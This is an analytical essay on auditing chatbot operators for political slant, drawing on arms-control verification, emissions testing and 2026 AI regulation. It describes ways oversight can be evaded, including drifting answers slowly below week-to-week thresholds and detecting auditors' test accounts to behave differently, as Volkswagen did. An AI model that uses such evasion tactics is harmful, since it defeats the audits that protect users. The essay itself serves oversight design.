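The formula also assumes that a cheater who is caught loses the gain. Courts very rarely annul a national election (Romania's did in 2024, over suspected online manipulation), so a provider caught after the vote would normally keep whatever it gained. Deterrence then requires p > G/P. With a gain of $300 million and a fine of $100 million, even certain detection would not deter the provider.

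Detection therefore has to come early, and the time available can shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between two rival countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts can advance faster the later it does so. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it restarted at the beginning, but only 5.7 months if it restarted after two years. As the catch-up time shortens, deterring cheating takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so they matter less than the direction of the effect.

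An operator's window is far shorter, because a new system prompt takes effect within minutes. The monthly checks that suit plutonium would be nearly useless here. Auditors can't expect to catch the change before it reaches anyone, but they may catch it before it reaches most people. In the earlier hypothetical election, a slanted chatbot changed the margin by 28,800 votes. If each of its users asks once, on a random day in the last four weeks, stopping the slant after a week limits the change to 7,200 votes, and stopping it after a day limits the change to about 1,000.

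Daily checks need a stricter standard of proof, however. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 28 daily tests of an unchanged model would raise at least one false alarm 76% of the time. Auditors also have to watch for slow changes, just as nuclear inspectors watch for a country removing nuclear material a few grams at a time. A provider that moved its model's answers by 0.05 points a week on a seven-point scale would pass every comparison with the week before, but the answers would move 2.6 points in a year. Comparing each week's answers with a fixed starting point would reveal the drift.

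### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms control is rare mainly because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An agreement needs enough inspection to make cheating too risky, but inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. If the least inspection that would assure one side is more than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

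In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a side was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting side would see any violation at once and could respond just as it would have without the agreement. While the agreement held, both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

Iraq is a clear example of a severe trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting the government. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections it allowed could not reassure the rest of the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. In hindsight, the obstruction was poor evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

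The trade-off is more severe when what inspectors need to see is close to other secrets. An audit of a chatbot's system prompt should therefore be fairly easy to accept, since the prompt contains little that a rival could use. Audits of training data or conversation records should be harder to accept, because training data reveals much of what makes a model valuable and conversation records expose users who never agreed to an audit. A provider may also worry, as Iraq did, about the inspectors' motives, since a government agency that learned exactly how the provider adjusts its model's political answers would know what to demand next.

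In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) apply the trade-off to technologies with both military and civilian uses. They assess 24 such technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use them.

| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: agreements with many ways to check | Warships: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
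| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

They call the last combination a "dead zone". When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration later judged that inspections would reveal too much about other military and commercial systems.

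Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, because its purpose is hidden in code that states won't open to inspection for fear of revealing too much else. Operator influence might be an easier case, although they don't discuss it. A slanted instruction can be hard to distinguish from an honest one, since telling a model to distrust mainstream sources could be a clumsy attempt at accuracy. But a consumer chatbot's prompt reveals little about a company's other work and nothing about a country's military. In that respect it is more like nuclear material, for which states have accepted intrusive inspections. Training data is closer to the dead zone.

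For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour instead of limiting capability. For a chatbot, that means checking its answers. They admit that this approach lets others respond only after the damage has begun.

### Nuclear lessons for AI

Baker is more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe, partly because his subject is easier to count. He considers rules on training runs that use thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms in the chips to help inspectors check what the chips did. He finds that the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. This record is encouraging but limited evidence, because few states are known to have attempted serious violations under those systems.

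Weaker systems did fail, including early IAEA safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites and missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Some of Iraq's secret work went on in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and outsiders learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the 1991 Gulf War. The negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret sites, and thought that states would not accept inspectors with wider access. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA began using powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples, and obtained new ones from dozens of states.

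An auditor who read only Grok's published prompts in July 2025 would have been in the same position as the inspectors in Iraq. Baker recommends starting with a limited system whose powers are easy to extend, because a scandal may suddenly make stricter checks acceptable.

Baker also describes managed access, which let states protect their secrets during inspections. Hosts escorted the inspectors and covered the parts of missiles that carry warheads, and cameras recorded without transmitting live pictures. AI companies could adapt such methods, and he thinks privacy-preserving ways to inspect chips are one of the main things still missing.

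Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what a full system might contain. It has to show that the declared uses of large numbers of chips comply with the rules, and that nobody has undeclared data centres. They propose six layers of checking that work largely independently:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
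- sensors that measure things like power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence work by states

The layers that rely on people could start soon, but the technical ones will probably be possible to circumvent until much more research is done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as possible today, though it takes too much labour for continuous monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how states could check compliance with limits on AI research.

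Much of this work concerns dangerous training runs, but some of it could also apply to operators. Serving a popular chatbot takes many chips, which an inspector could count, but the count wouldn't reveal a slanted system prompt because changing the prompt doesn't require different chips. Baker and colleagues want to verify that a model's outputs came from the declared model and code. If the declaration included the system prompt, this check would reveal an undeclared edit.

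Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A secret training run might need dozens of people, any of whom could report it, but a single employee can edit a prompt, perhaps without anyone else knowing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

| Element of arms control | Counterpart for a chatbot | Does it carry over? |
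|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Lists of prompts, filters, blocked sites and training runs | Yes |
| Starting inventory | Saved answers and a fingerprint of the weights on a fixed date | Yes |
| Managed access | Auditors read secret rules in a secure room | Yes |
| Significant quantity | A shift large enough, and seen by enough people, to matter | Yes, in a different unit |
| Material accounting | A count of the copies of a model | No |
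| Weeks or months to respond | Minutes between an edit and its first effects | No |
| A stockpile to limit | Influence over users | No |
| Retaliation by the other side | Users switching to another chatbot | Only weakly |

An inventory can reveal that 8 kg of plutonium has left a plant, but not that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original is still there. Proposals for AI treaties avoid this problem by counting hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors have to account for all the computing above it. That could work for a ban on large training runs, but it is little use against an operator, who can change the model's answers without using more computing.

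Influence is also a relationship between an operator and its users, so it can grow while the operator does nothing. If a local newspaper closes and its readers start asking a chatbot about the council, the provider's attention share rises without any change to the model. An inspector could not call this rise a violation, but it would give the provider's next edit to the model more effect than its last.

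Rival states can also respond to cheating by breaking the agreement themselves, which gives each a reason to comply. ChatGPT's users can't retaliate against OpenAI this way. They can leave if they find out it has cheated, but only a regulator or a court can penalize it, and the state may abuse that power. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

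Inspectors of chatbots would also struggle to agree on their findings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. Published audits of political slant, for example, differ on whether Grok leans left.

### Limits on changes and shares

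A rule could avoid the argument about neutrality by limiting changes. This rule and the others below are inferences from the comparison with arms control. Baker and the other researchers did not propose them, and nobody has tested them on a chatbot.

A provider would register a baseline by letting auditors save its model's answers to a list of political questions. If the answers later moved by more than 0.3 standard deviations and the provider had not declared a change, it would have to explain why. Detecting a shift of that size takes about 175 baseline answers and 175 later ones, so the test is easy to run. A shift should lead to questions before a fine, because the provider may have a good explanation, such as a candidate's withdrawal or a court ruling.

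But such a rule protects whatever slant the model had on the first day. A provider could even slant its model before registering it. Publishing the saved answers would let critics attack the starting point, but it wouldn't force the provider to change it.

A limit on audience share would address influence that grows even when the provider changes nothing. A regulator could apply the strictest checks only to providers above a set score on the media power index, such as one point. Small deployers would then avoid the cost of daily audits, and a provider whose audience grew would face closer scrutiny before it did anything wrong.

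Software can change too quickly for outsiders to respond, and notice periods would restore some of that time. The IAEA once asked countries for a new plant's preliminary design 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 its board decided that countries should provide it as soon as they decide to build. Providers could similarly declare, 30 days before an election, any changes they plan to make to a model's political instructions, and make no others until polling day. The model's news sources would have to be exempt, because a chatbot missing a month of news would be worse than a slightly slanted one.

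A freeze also needs an exception for emergencies. OpenAI's hurried edit in April 2025 was a repair, and a 30-day wait would have harmed users. Baker notes that START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, similarly let each side suspend almost all inspections while it dispersed its forces in a crisis, on the understanding that this would be rare. A provider could make urgent repairs during a freeze if it logged the exact text and showed it to auditors the same day.

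Each edit could also require several signatures, including one from outside the company to guard against its own leaders. But a veto would make the outsider another operator, so it may be safer to let them record an objection and publish it after a short delay.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that any AI version of the IAEA would have to settle what it attests to, what triggers closer scrutiny and how its responses escalate. For a chatbot, the inspector might attest to the text the model receives, look more closely after an undeclared shift in the model's answers, and escalate from requesting an explanation to publishing the findings to imposing a fine. The paper also warns that enforcement becomes hard when governments are in conflict. The domestic equivalent is a government that declines to act because it likes the chatbot's slant.

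### Newspapers, slot machines and diesel cars

Some domestic rules, such as media ownership law, fit this problem better than a treaty between rivals does. Media ownership law limits how large a share a company can hold, whether or not the company has misused it. In Germany, the law presumes that a broadcaster has dominant power over opinion if its channels average 30% of television viewing over a year. The regulator can then require it to sell some of its holdings or give airtime to independent producers. For a chatbot, the equivalent of airtime might be a second answer from an independent model. But a share limit doesn't detect slant, so a provider below the threshold could still slant every answer it gives.

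Slot machines are a better comparison for checking that an operator runs approved software. Nevada's gaming regulator tests each program before approving it, and its agents can later compare the program in a casino's machine with the approved version. This works because the programs change rarely and the rule is numerical. A machine has to return at least 75% of stakes over the long run. A chatbot's prompt may change every week, and there is no agreed numerical standard for fairness. The slot-machine system was also vulnerable to insiders. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer who worked for the regulator, rigged some of the machines. An office that held the approved prompts for every chatbot would be an attractive target for similar abuse.

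Vehicle emissions testing shows how a product that can detect a test may behave differently during it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators made clear that they would not approve its diesel models for the following year without an adequate explanation.

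A provider could detect an auditor's test accounts and treat them differently, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions tests. Auditors could instead use volunteers' own accounts, which would be like testing a car on the road. The West Virginia researchers who road-tested Volkswagen's cars didn't need the company's permission, and auditors should be equally free to test chatbots without a provider's consent. Terms of service that ban automated questions could hinder them.

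The case is also a warning about relying on large fines. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, far more than it could have hoped to save on pollution controls. By the deterrence formula, even a small chance of detection should have been enough to deter the cheating. The people responsible presumably thought the chance was close to zero, or expected someone else to pay.

### Laws and pledges at the end of 2026

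The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the models behind the main chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model through its interface or source code, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Deterring a violation worth €200 million to that provider would then require a detection probability above 25%, assuming that a provider that is caught loses the €200 million as well as paying the maximum fine.

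The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on models that pose a systemic risk, and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Like many arms control limits, this threshold is countable, but it measures the size of the training run rather than how many people the model reaches. The Act also does not require general-purpose models to be politically neutral. Under a voluntary code of practice, providers are asked to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which might cover a deliberate slant aimed at a large population. The European Commission could find such a slant if it investigated, but it would probably need a tip to know where to look.

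American federal rules address neutrality directly, though only for models that the government buys. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, says that developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into those models unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing system prompts and evaluations, without revealing weights. This disclosure could expose a slanted instruction. But the government is both the customer and the judge of what counts as neutral, so the rule offers no protection when officials want the slant. If officials did tell the America.gov chatbot to stop discussing the 2020 election, the same administration would be unlikely to object when auditing it.

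Illinois's audit law would help only if auditors had to look for this kind of misuse. An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan will pass a slanted model if the plan doesn't mention slant.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary. President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Good internal controls could catch an employee's unauthorised edit but would do little about a decision by the company's leaders. The government that sponsored the accord might also want to influence the answers itself.

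Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could see more than any of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. The pledges are part of a debate about how fast AI should advance, so the evaluators may spend their time on dangerous capabilities and never read the system prompt.

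The table gives a rough judgement of what each instrument would reveal.

| Instrument | An employee's secret edit | A slant chosen by the company | A slant demanded by a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers | Only after an investigation | Possibly, after a tip | Possibly, if the government is outside the EU |
| US neutrality rules | Possibly, in products sold to agencies | Partly, through disclosed prompts | Unlikely if the US government is responsible |
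| Illinois's audit law | Depends on the scope of the audit | Depends on the scope | Depends on the scope |
| White House accord | Possibly, through internal controls | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Embedded evaluators | Likely, if they see live changes | Likely, if they can also publish | Possibly, unless secrecy laws silence them |

A contract could set the terms the evaluators need to be useful. They would need to see every change to prompts, filters and routing as it happens, and be free to publish their findings without the company's approval. They would also need protection from dismissal, because otherwise the company could silence them by removing them the week before an election.
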